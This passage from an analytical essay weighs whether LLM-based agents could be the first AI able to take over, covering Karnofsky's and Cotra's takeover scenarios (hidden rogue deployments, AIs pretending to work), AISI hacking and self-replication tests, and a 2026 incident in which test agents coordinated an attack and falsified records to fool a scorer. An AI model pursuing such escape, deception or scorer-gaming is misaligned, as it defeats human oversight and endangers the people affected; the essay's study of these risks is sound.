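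Byrnes doesn't believe the prediction, because he expects LLMs to remain useful research tools, in the same category as Google or PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks. He wrote this in June 2025. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, then LLMs already do more than an ordinary tool. METR measured progress on LLMs, but coding agents also speed up experiments with toy models, which Byrnes thinks will lead researchers to AGI. If people alone needed 5 to 25 more years, and agents doubled the pace throughout, the wait would be 2.5 to 12.5 years.

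He also answers that he's not sure he cares who finds the new paradigm. He regards the world before that paradigm arrives as a lesser problem, which most alignment researchers are already working on. This seems right as a point about the technical problem.

But the circumstances would be different if agents made the discovery. Byrnes worries that once the algorithm is known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and that governments could do little about it. Agents that run a whole research programme would probably belong to a large company with data centres that a government can find, and the company might be able to keep the algorithm secret for a while. Agents good enough to invent the successor might also be good enough to help study its dangers. Byrnes doubts that LLMs will ever be that good. He also expects no such help from the successor, because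 by the time it could do useful alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it. Any help would have to come from the LLM-based agents before the switch, and the company would have to use them for safety work instead of finishing the new system.

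## How much capability would a takeover need?

Byrnes expects the successor to LLMs to be capable of taking control almost as soon as it works. LLM-based agents might become capable of it earlier, without becoming AGI. Taking control means winning only one contest, so an agent might manage it by being very good at hacking, persuasion and organisation, even if it could never found a new branch of mathematics. Conversely, a single AGI on one closely guarded computer might be able to do any desk job and still have no chance against humanity. One LessWrong commenter noted that exceptionally intelligent people have not taken over the world, although none of them could make copies of themselves.

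A takeover also requires less capability if people have already handed more over to AI systems. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a stage she calls AI production supremacy, when the chip factories, power plants and other industry behind AI would produce more if people stopped taking part. She thinks that by then every country would depend on a fully automated military, and that taking over would be trivial for AI systems if they wanted to. It would be much harder for the same systems if the soldiers were still human.

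### Winning by invention or by numbers

In the older picture of a takeover, one AI is far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers" that could redesign itself, break into software all over the world, manipulate people and get rich quickly. It would win by discovering things that human science hasn't, such as how to build weapons cheap and powerful enough to defeat any army, and it would plan well enough that nobody noticed in time.

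In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that even AIs no smarter than people could defeat humanity, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He supposes that AIs can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, and that for some reason they coordinate to overthrow humanity.

His argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. If training takes C arithmetic operations and one copy needs f operations per second, then the computing used for training could instead run

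C / (f × 3.15 × 10^7)

copies for a year, because a year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds. Karnofsky takes his figures from an earlier report by Cotra. With C at 10^30 and f at 10^14, the result is about 300 million copies, which is 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it, so he thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

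The starting number of copies depends heavily on how much computing it takes to train a human-level system. Karnofsky had 2036 in mind and assumed a training run of 10^30 operations, which is 50,000 times what GPT-4 took. If LLM-based agents reach human level sooner, after a smaller training run, the same formula gives far fewer copies.

| Operations used in training | Copies for a year, at 10^14 per second each | Copies for a year, at 10^15 per second each |
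|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 320 million | 32 million |
| 10^28 | 3.2 million | 320,000 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 3,200 |

A company could run more copies than this by using all its hardware, but in the bottom row the AIs would still start out roughly as numerous as the staff of a large firm. They could not overwhelm anyone by numbers until there were far more of them, and that growth would give people some time to notice.

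Many companies and governments will have AI, so Karnofsky also has to explain why people couldn't use their own AIs to fight back. He answers that the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans, if AIs collectively have different goals from ours and are willing to work together. That is a large assumption. If half the world's AIs stayed loyal, people would have as many AI workers as the attackers, plus nearly all the land, factories and weapons. His argument can therefore work with less intelligent AIs than Bostrom's, but it requires much more agreement among them.

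### What ordinary agents would have to manage

The obvious defence is to switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make a takeover harder, and concludes that the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could run servers safely. Human allies might hold the property in their own names because the AIs had threatened them, deceived them or sincerely promised to treat them well later. Or the AIs might stay on a company's servers and pretend to do the company's work.

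He expects the AIs to behave well for most of this time, as people do before a revolution, because isolated attacks would fail. There would probably be warning signs, as there are before civil wars, but fighting can still break out very quickly once people see a chance of winning.

Running fewer AIs would not clearly be safer. If developers ran human-level AI on only a small share of the world's computers, the rest would be what Carl Shulman, a researcher Karnofsky consulted, calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". An AI that escaped could copy itself with little competition for server space. Money would be less of an obstacle, since AIs with the skills of well-paid programmers or traders could earn it online.

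Eventually the AIs would also need an industry that runs without people. Cotra calls AIs that have one a self-sufficient AI population, meaning that they could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to use robots to maintain the power supply and data centres, and to grow they would have to mine quartz, turn it into chips and build more power stations. AIs that killed everyone before reaching this stage would destroy themselves as well. But Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could take control and keep it while still depending on people for physical work.

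Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), she discusses this with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI and gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years. Lee expected delivery robots, which already worked well six years ago, to spread more than they have. He thinks today's humanoid robots have poor hands and break too often. Factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that very capable AIs could work out the rest by trial and error.

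The two disagree less about manufacturing than their dates suggest. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. After n years they will have made

10,000 × (2^n − 1)

robots, which passes 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th. Lee himself allows 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to that many. What he disputes is that the prototype exists. Cotra thinks that today's robots mainly lack good enough brains, which progress in AI would supply, while Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either.

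The number of people the AIs would still need may matter more for a takeover. Cotra asked Lee about a society in which AI makes all the decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told. She thought that with millions of robots, a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thought it would take at least millions, since somebody has to be at each mine and in each crawl space to do the 1% of the job the robot can't. He agreed that such a society would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but he didn't think people would put up with it. The AIs would then need a way to make tens of millions of people obey, which some human governments have managed with far less information about each person.

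### Reasons to worry less

In 2025, a LessWrong writer who had long feared losing control of AI explained why LLM-based agents had become a smaller part of that fear. The writer's main reason was that these agents seemed likely to level off at about the intelligence of a smart human, even if developers stopped them from making things up, and so wouldn't invent the kind of science that gives one side a decisive advantage.

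The writer thought that LLMs would find it hard to improve themselves. An agent could rewrite its own scaffold, but a new base model takes weeks or months of training and a great deal of hardware, so people would have to agree to it and progress would stay fairly slow. The writer also thought that AI companies' intentions had improved. Around 2020, by the writer's account, people building AGI were roughly content for a benevolent one to take over, whereas now they try to build AIs that won't. The writer hoped that only well-resourced groups, such as militaries, could make an AI with both the goal of taking over and the ability to do it.

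The ceiling is a good argument against Bostrom's picture but has little force against Karnofsky's, which assumes AIs of human ability from the start. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another post from the same community, argues that cheap copying would let the first AGIs transform the world even if they were not much more intelligent than the most intelligent humans. A commenter on the 2025 post doubted that "smart human level" describes LLMs, since they could already win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad but couldn't handle long contexts as well as people. The post's writer agreed that LLMs' abilities are uneven, but wasn't convinced that together they would be enough for a takeover, and admitted that nobody knows how much is enough. That admission weakens the original argument, because the ceiling is reassuring only if we know that a takeover requires more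 capability than it allows.

An LLM needs human help to train its successor, but AI companies are eager to provide it. Slow progress is a better reason for comfort, because it gives people more chances to catch a growing population of agents, whether or not those agents invent anything. The companies' changed intentions make a deliberate handover less likely, but a company can still lose control by accident.

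Another argument is that LLM-based agents are particularly weak at making medium-length plans and at recovering when a plan goes wrong. The first agents with enough other skills to be dangerous might therefore find it hard to make good plans, and plan less than a person of similar ability would. This matters because a failed takeover attempt would put everyone on guard. A much stronger AI could run a separate plan for each country at the same time, and keep going when some failed.

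One reader concluded that weak AIs will probably make the first takeover attempts, because they will exist before strong ones, and that one of those attempts might succeed. If the argument about planning is right, the more likely result is a series of clumsy attempts that people can see and learn from. But that argument assumes that planning improves no faster than the other skills, and developers are training agents on longer and longer tasks.

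Byrnes thinks LLMs have permanent limits, but he doesn't claim that those limits make them safe. In 2023 he told a commenter that he had only just begun to consider whether LLMs might be good enough for a successful coup even if they were far from the best possible algorithm. He still expected that they wouldn't be, but he wasn't confident enough to argue against other people preparing for that possibility.

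Byrnes took much the same view when he talked to Liron Shapira in early 2026. Shapira suggested that destroying the world might take no new ideas, and Byrnes answered that people who believe this should work on LLM safety. He thought LLMs would be unable to wipe out humans and then run the world by themselves, which he found a little reassuring, but he added that they could perhaps keep humans as slaves. The limits he describes apply to new concepts, and people already know how to do nearly everything on Karnofsky's list.

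### What tests and one real attack have measured

Hacking is the easiest of these skills to test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

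Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design* reports that by May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the network attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to be sure that the newer version is better, because the 95% interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes and 26% to 88% for 6. As with other long tasks, a small gain in reliability could also account for the difference. If the model can't recover from mistakes, raising its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the number of complete attacks.

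Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that in its test, AISI told Claude Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The network was also vulnerable, and The New Stack's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time* reports AISI's warning that performance against well-defended targets remains uncertain. The test is good evidence that an agent can carry out a long attack without help, but it doesn't measure whether the agent could keep control of a network once someone tried to take it back.

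AISI's work on self-replication is closer to what Karnofsky's AIs would need to survive a shutdown. Its benchmark, RepliBench, covers four capabilities that an AI would need to copy itself across the internet, divided into 20 evaluations with 86 tasks. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described the work as "simplified self-replication". Success rates had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

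An agent that can do 60% of the component tasks is much less than 60% of the way to copying itself, because it needs all four capabilities at once. If each worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four would work only 13% of the time. In practice, the weakest capability sets the limit. Transformer reports that models still had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources, so AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. These results are from 2025 and predate the models that completed the network attack.

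Both tests involve only one agent at a time, so they leave out the coordination that Karnofsky's argument depends on. The best evidence on coordination comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that early accounts suggested one or two agents were involved. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

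Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score.

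The agents developed an organisation within days, though nobody had designed one for them. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to it. Agents recruited others, passed on parts of their own assignments and agreed on words for claiming a job or telling others to stop. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with a long time to work.

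This is strong evidence for the part of Karnofsky's argument that had seemed most speculative, that separate AIs would find each other and cooperate without anyone telling them to. But about 95% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would take the same side. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. Karnofsky also starts with a population about 250,000 times larger than the 1,200 agents in this incident.

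The agents also depended on OpenAI for all their computing. By the morning of 12 July, many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, partly for that reason and partly because the attack had found little of use. The agents had organised an attack, but they had not shown that they could keep running after the test that started them ended.

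Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, said the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. This alarmed readers, one of whom pointed out that the means usually imagined for a takeover, such as armies of robots, would not exist within six months. Cotra clarified that she thought agents would probably be capable of a rogue deployment by then, meaning a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company. The company would keep supplying computing power and training better models, and the hidden agents would try to win over each new model. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company, and by then governments and armies might depend on the company's systems.

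Until very late, people would provide the money, servers and robots that agents on this path needed. But the agents would have to stay hidden for months or years from people who were looking for them. The July agents hardly tried to hide. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, but every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Wherever the agents explained their reasons, they wanted to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

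## How likely is this route, and why do estimates differ?

Few people have published a probability that LLM-based agents will be the first AI able to take over. In March 2025, Herd estimated "maybe around 60%" for takeover-capable AGI, counting any agent whose model learned substantially from human language. He gave this figure as a reason to take the route seriously and didn't show a calculation. Most other published figures range from 15% to 95%, but they are for related events, such as LLMs becoming AGI or the first AGI having a certain architecture.

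### What people have estimated

In his 2025 criticism of Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt gave an estimate close to Herd's. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2035, he thought it about 65% likely that LLMs would have basically scaled to AGI, or at least to the full automation of AI research. He included models that start as LLMs and then go through reinforcement learning on agentic tasks, so his definition is about as broad as Herd's. But he thought it only about 30% likely that developers would reach superintelligence basically by scaling LLMs. A takeover-capable AI could be at either level or in between. If Karnofsky is right that AIs of human ability could win because there would be so many of them, the 65% estimate is more relevant.

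*4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 post from the same community, is much more sceptical. It gives a 5% chance that current LLMs are already generally intelligent, a 10% chance that they will become so in a sudden jump, and a 5% chance that LLMs never become AGI but automate research on LLMs and end up dangerous. The remaining 80% covers cases where LLMs can't automate that research, or can but without alarming results. The writer warns that the numbers are only meant to illustrate words like "most" and "implausible".

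LLMs might become dangerous without becoming AGI, a possibility that is easy to overlook. The post describes a hypothetical system with a 50% chance of finishing, within hours, a familiar kind of task that would take a person a thousand years, but which still gets 9.9 minus 9.11 wrong. The writer would bet against such a system killing everyone, but isn't sure that defeating humanity requires any innovation. A commenter on *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* describes a similar system that could eradicate humanity and insists it still wouldn't be AGI. Herd's wording requires both AGI and the ability to take over, so it may exclude such a system, although anyone preparing for a takeover would want to include it.

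In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes put "pretty low weight" on the categories that include LLMs, but gave no percentage. He was nervous about ruling out the broadest category, systems that merely resemble or involve LLMs, because it must include many possibilities he had never thought of.

The figure that sceptics quote most often comes from a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran among its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up LLMs was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. But the question was about "scaling up current AI approaches", which includes more than LLMs. It was also only about scaling, so someone who thinks an LLM needs a proper memory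 and a proof checker could answer "very unlikely" and still agree with Herd.

Many respondents may have thought something like this. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists weaknesses that the AAAI panel found in current systems, including poor long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured episodic memory. Herd expects better software and training to supply much of what is missing.

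The 76% may well come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI. Most of the percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety are exact multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. Two thirds of all respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when models that reason at length were new. The survey is decent evidence that academic researchers doubted that scaling alone would be enough, but it gives no probability that LLM-based agents will fail.

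Matthew Barnett asked users of the forecasting platform Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* Around October 2024, the median of 267 forecasts was 95% and the mean was 84.8%, so a minority must have given much lower figures. These forecasts give at most an upper limit for the LLM route, because they also cover other deep learning systems, such as LeCun's world models.

Prices on Manifold, where people bet play money, depend heavily on how the question is worded. In May 2026, *Will tweaking current Large Language Models (LLMs) lead us to achieving Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* stood at 19%, with 27 traders. *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?* had reached 74% in June 2025, up from 48% the previous December. The second question is about possibility, so "yes" would be correct even if LLMs took a century to reach AGI. One trader complained that it could never resolve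 to "no", since nobody can prove that LLMs will always fall short.

Manifold's market *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* stood at 44% in February 2026. It looks like the closest match to Herd's question, but an LLM built mainly on Mamba would count as a "no" and a world model built on the transformer's attention mechanism as a "yes". The market is also void if there is no AGI by 2049. Another Manifold market, *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, was at 31%, but it had only eight traders, too few for that probability to be very informative.

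### A simple model

The disagreements are easier to compare with a formula. Let q be the probability that LLM-based agents never become takeover-capable, however long developers keep trying. If they can, let a be the chance per year that they do, and let b be the chance per year that some other kind of AI does. When both routes are open, the chance that neither has succeeded after t years is e^(−(a+b)t). Adding up a × e^(−(a+b)t) over all future times gives a/(a+b), the chance that the LLM route succeeds first. Therefore

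P(LLM first) = (1 − q) × a/(a + b).

The inputs in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them.

| Case | q | a | b | P(LLM first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 58% |
| LLM route twice as fast | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 64% |
| Other routes twice as fast | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Strong doubts about LLMs | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 8% |
| Strong doubts, LLM route twice as fast | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 9% |

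The starting case gives a result near Herd's figure, but other plausible inputs give very different results, so this doesn't confirm his estimate. Published forecasts offer some guidance on a and b. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* cites Greenblatt's forecast of a 15% chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 and 45% by the start of 2033. If the LLM route is 70% likely to be open and accounts for the whole 45%, the chance of success by 2033 given an open route is 0.45/0.7, or 64%. Over a little more than seven years, that is about 0.14 a year. This is only a rough match for a = 0.15, because automated research is not the same as the ability to take over.

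A 10% chance of a new paradigm leading to AGI within three years, which seemed easier to defend than Alexander's 25%, makes b 0.035 a year. Byrnes expects the new paradigm in 5 to 25 years. Treating the midpoint, 15 years, as the point of even odds makes b (ln 2)/15, or 0.046. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* expects it sooner, calling ten years implausibly long and starting the range at zero to five. Even odds at five years would make b about 0.14. With q at 0.8 and a still at 0.15, P(LLM first) is then 10%.

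Several of the model's assumptions are probably false. It holds a and b constant, although Greenblatt's forecast implies about 5% a year before 2029 and 11% a year afterwards. It treats the routes as separate, although a hybrid might belong to both and progress on one might help the other. It also assumes somebody eventually builds a takeover-capable AI. If a lasting worldwide halt had a chance h each year, h would be added to a and b in the denominator, and an h of 0.03 would lower the starting case from 58% to 50%.

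### What forecasts of dates can tell us

Most forecasters predict when AGI will arrive without predicting how. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the main surveys. In one from 2023, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. Neither result specifies a type of AI. Metaculus also mostly collects dates, and *Forecasting AGI* points out that AGI might arrive before a question's criteria are met, so even these dates only roughly indicate when AGI will arrive.

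A date alone can't identify the route someone expects. In the model, the probability that no takeover-capable AI exists after t years is

q × e^(−bt) + (1 − q) × e^(−(a+b)t).

In the starting case, this falls to one half after about 5.8 years. It takes about as long for someone who strongly doubts LLMs (q = 0.9) but expects rivals to move fast (b = 0.11). People with these two views would give a survey the same median date, but the chance that LLM-based agents get there first is 58% in the starting case and 6% for the doubter.

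A forecast of when AGI will arrive is more informative when the forecaster also gives an opinion on routes other than LLMs. Someone who expects AGI within three years and sees nothing promising outside LLMs must expect it to come from LLMs. The AI Futures Project extrapolates from METR's time horizons, which are measurements of LLM-based agents, so its forecasts are largely about how soon this route would succeed and are less useful for estimating q.

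AGI is also more likely to come from LLM-based agents if it arrives early. In the starting case, these agents account for 76% of the probability of success in the first five years, compared with 58% overall, because most late arrivals occur in worlds where LLMs never work. Greenblatt's 65% applies only if AGI arrives before 2035, so his estimate without that condition should be lower. Herd's 60% has no such condition, so Herd may be more confident in this route than Greenblatt.

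*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that none of these forecasters has a track record on AGI. It also mentions a tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of the year, though the evidence for it is limited. This tendency may be a bias, but it would be reasonable if breakthroughs arrive at random, as *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* assumes for the next paradigm, because the expected wait would stay the same until the breakthrough happened. In that case, b in the model would be constant.

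### Where the disagreement lies

Estimates differ partly because they count different outcomes as success for the LLM route. In the starting case, other kinds of AI come first 42% of the time. If LLM-based agents do most of the work of building half of those, counting them as successes raises the route's probability from 58% to 79%, with no change in what anyone expects to happen. Differences in counting also explain part of the gap between 19% and 74% on Manifold, and part of the gap between Greenblatt's 65% and 30%.

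Theories of intelligence mostly affect q, and q matters more than the other inputs. Since a/(a+b) can't exceed 1, P(LLM first) can't exceed 1 − q, however fast the LLM route is moving. Byrnes's reasons for giving LLMs little weight were mainly theoretical. In a footnote to his 2023 essay, he also assumed that LLMs were so far ahead of other approaches that they would either plateau soon or win the race. This implies that a is much larger than b, so q determines nearly the whole result, and disagreements about the slope of METR's chart would have little effect on his estimate.

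People who agree on q can still disagree about the trend. Naam's evidence that agents improve more slowly on real work than on benchmarks supports a lower a, while METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models faster supports a higher one. In the starting case, doubling a adds only six percentage points to the route's probability, because LLM-based agents already win five times out of six if they can win at all. The trend has a much larger effect on the estimated date. It can have a larger effect on the choice of route only if it also changes someone's estimate of q.

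Views about rivals to LLMs differ widely. Greenblatt expects gradual progress, while Byrnes describes an obscure algorithm that overtakes everything within two years. The value of b depends only on when a rival arrives, so a new paradigm can be very dangerous and still be unlikely to come first. Byrnes's main disagreement with other researchers about speed concerns what happens after the new paradigm starts to work. The model leaves that period out, so someone can accept his account of it without giving LLMs as low a weight as he does.

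### How 2026 should change the estimates

How much new evidence changes q depends on how much more likely that evidence is under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose a result is twice as likely if the LLM route is open as if it is closed. Someone with q = 0.3 has odds of 3 to 7 that the route is closed. The result changes those odds to 3 to 14, so q falls to 0.18 and P(LLM first) rises from 58% to 69%. For someone with q = 0.9, the odds change from 9 to 1 to 9 to 2, so q falls to 0.82 and P(LLM first) rises from 8% to 15%. Moving q from 0.9 to 0.3 would take evidence that is 21 times as likely if the route is open as if it is closed.

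Anyone who had predicted that LLMs could never handle new games or prove new theorems should lower q a good deal in light of ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. People whose doubts were about continual learning or research judgement, where agents' results in 2026 were weaker, should change it less. A commenter on *A bear case* points out that researchers have often wrongly thought a task required general intelligence, as Douglas Hofstadter did about chess and Alan Turing did about his conversation test. This is a fair reason not to treat every benchmark AI passes as a step towards AGI. The commenter thinks the tests AI has not yet passed are better, because a system that passed them would be pretty close to AGI. But these tests might give no warning until the last moment, although partial success on tests that run for weeks could give some.

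Rising benchmark scores hardly change Byrnes's view because, as he now states it, they are about as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. By the odds calculation, his q should then stay where it is, and he can't claim the scores as support either.

One part of his reasoning has held up less well. When a commenter asked him in 2023 how much GPT-4 had changed his mind, he said he had updated less on what GPT could do than on seeing reasonable friends, who had spent much more time with LLMs, conclude that it was approaching the singularity. He added that he thought reinforcement learning was necessary for dangerous capability, and that the human-feedback training of the time didn't count because it was only a fine-tuning step. Developers have since made reinforcement learning far more central to agents. His later arguments about imitation and continual learning don't depend on that distinction,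 but anyone who shared only his 2023 reason should now have a lower q.

METR's report on Anthropic is a reason to raise *a*, and the money going to AMI and Ineffable is a reason to raise *b*, though a funding round is weak evidence that an idea works. If agents speed up all AI research by the same factor, *a* and *b* rise together, so the first takeover-capable AI arrives sooner but P(LLM first) doesn't change. So far, agents have probably helped LLM research more than other AI research, because the companies that own the best agents use them to improve LLMs. That slightly favours the LLM route, unless agents begin to find new paradigms.

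### Wide margins of error

In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (March 2025), Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher who was about to join Anthropic, argued that people on both sides were too sure of themselves. He wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if LLMs surpassed human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if in five years they were only cheaper and somewhat better. He thought something in between was more likely than either. He wrote that he is the naysayer among alignment researchers in San Francisco, but that the average programmer would think him crazy for expecting so much. This difference between groups is a good reason to ask who took part in any survey.

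His case rests partly on his own mistakes. Until about 2021, he regarded LLMs as research toys and was fairly certain that a model trained to predict the next token couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks sceptics to commit in advance to a line that LLMs won't cross. Physical laws explain why no tower or hot-air balloon can reach the moon, but he knows of no law that sets a similar limit on LLMs. His candidates for such a line include learning from very little data, doing better than the training data and producing new knowledge. He thought LLMs had already partly crossed the first two.

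He is just as doubtful about extrapolation. NASA's share of the US federal budget was 0.1% in 1958, rose tenfold in three years and fourfold again in the next four. People who expected a moon base could not know that the share would halve within another five years and never recover. LLM training has also relied on rapidly growing budgets, from tens of thousands of dollars for the most expensive run in 2019 to tens of millions five years later. He proposed that, if the optimistic future was coming, a clear demonstration that one generation of models can be trained on the outputs of the last should appear within a year or two. It has appeared, since reinforcement learning on a model's own successful attempts is now standard, but this alone does not rule out the plateau.

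Applying his advice to the model means trying ranges instead of single values. With a at 0.15, P(LLM first) is 75% if q is 0.1 and b is 0.03, and 5% if q is 0.9 and b is 0.14. Serious people hold views close to both ends. Greenblatt was similarly unsure of his own 65%, which he said he might change substantially on reflection, although he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. With margins this wide, a ten-point difference between two estimates is unimportant, though some values are still more reasonable than others.

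### If LLMs have not automated AI research by 2032

One of Greenblatt's readers would become much more confident that a new paradigm is necessary if LLMs haven't basically scaled to fully automating AI research by 2030 to 2032. By then, computing power will be able to keep growing only if companies build new chip factories, and the easily available training data will have run out. Simple scaling would then take decades to achieve what it now achieves in years, which leaves time for someone to find a more data-efficient method.

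The model can show how large the update should be. If the LLM route is open, the chance that it has still not succeeded after t years is e^(−at), so after t years without success by any route, q becomes

q / (q + (1 − q) × e^(−at)).

In the starting case, if six years pass after the end of 2026 without takeover-capable AGI, q rises from 0.30 to 0.51 and P(LLM first) falls from 58% to 41%. This update is substantial, but it would be huge only for someone who had expected success by the end of 2032. Someone who gave an open route a 90% chance of working by then would raise q from 0.30 to 0.81.

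The reader's argument about chips and data also implies that *a* would drop after the deadline. If *q* is 0.51 and *a* falls to 0.05, P(LLM first) is about 30%. The proposal is therefore reasonable, and it usefully sets a date. But a government ban or a voluntary pause could also cause the delay, which then wouldn't be evidence about what LLMs can do. Full automation is also a stricter standard than the ability to take over, if taking over doesn't require new ideas.

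Success before the deadline would be clearer evidence than failure. If LLMs did all of AI research without human help, including choosing what to try, that would contradict Byrnes's expectation that they will remain tools. It would also be very hard to explain their research as a combination of things people had already done.

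## Does aligning a language model align the agent built on it?

Someone can agree with Herd that LLM-based agents will probably come first and still see no reason to study their alignment separately, because an agent gets its judgement from an LLM and many researchers already work on making LLMs behave well. In the comments under his question, Herd called this position reasonable, but he was puzzled that so little work dealt with the new problems that might arise once an LLM runs by itself for a long time.

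The position implies that an LLM that behaves well in conversation will also behave well when it has tools, works for days and keeps notes. Experiments on small models mostly contradict this, although further training on agent tasks restores much of the good behavior. Results for frontier models conflict, and there are hardly any for agents with lasting memory.

### Reasons to expect alignment to carry over

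Each action an agent takes starts as text generated by the same weights that produce answers in a chat. If training has made the model tend to refuse to help with fraud, that tendency should still be there at step 500 of a long job.

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) provides some evidence that a model's values carry over to the agent built on it. Three models working on coding tasks readily dropped instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, but resisted pressure to give up those values. However, the values could also override legitimate instructions. Anyone able to add comments to the code could invent a security problem and get the agent to ignore its operator. The agents also tended to violate instructions more often as a run went on.

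Another reason for optimism is that people can read what an agent is doing. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that these agents keep their goals in ordinary language, so people can predict their behaviour from their beliefs and desires, as they would a person's. Herd thinks other routes to AGI look much harder to align because those systems won't think in English. He increasingly suspects that researchers should deliberately build human-like LLM agents.

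Developers can also have a scaffold repeat the same rules to the model at every call and make the model consult them before it acts. In *System 2 alignment*, Herd describes three methods of this kind. With deliberation, the model reasons about its rules or goals before deciding. With review, a fresh copy of the LLM might check an important action before the agent carries it out. Thought management means checking whether the agent is thinking about the right things. Herd expects developers to build all three for commercial reasons, such as to avoid paying hundreds of dollars for a pointless subtask, and then to reuse them for alignment at little extra cost.

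OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", announced in December 2024, is an early example. OpenAI trained a model to reason about a written set of rules before answering, and a second LLM scored whether the final answer followed them. In one case a user hid a forbidden request in a cipher. The model decoded the request, recognized it as forbidden and refused. Herd finds the tests convincing, but he doesn't count the method as alignment in the full sense, because it shapes the habits of a system that isn't strongly goal-directed.

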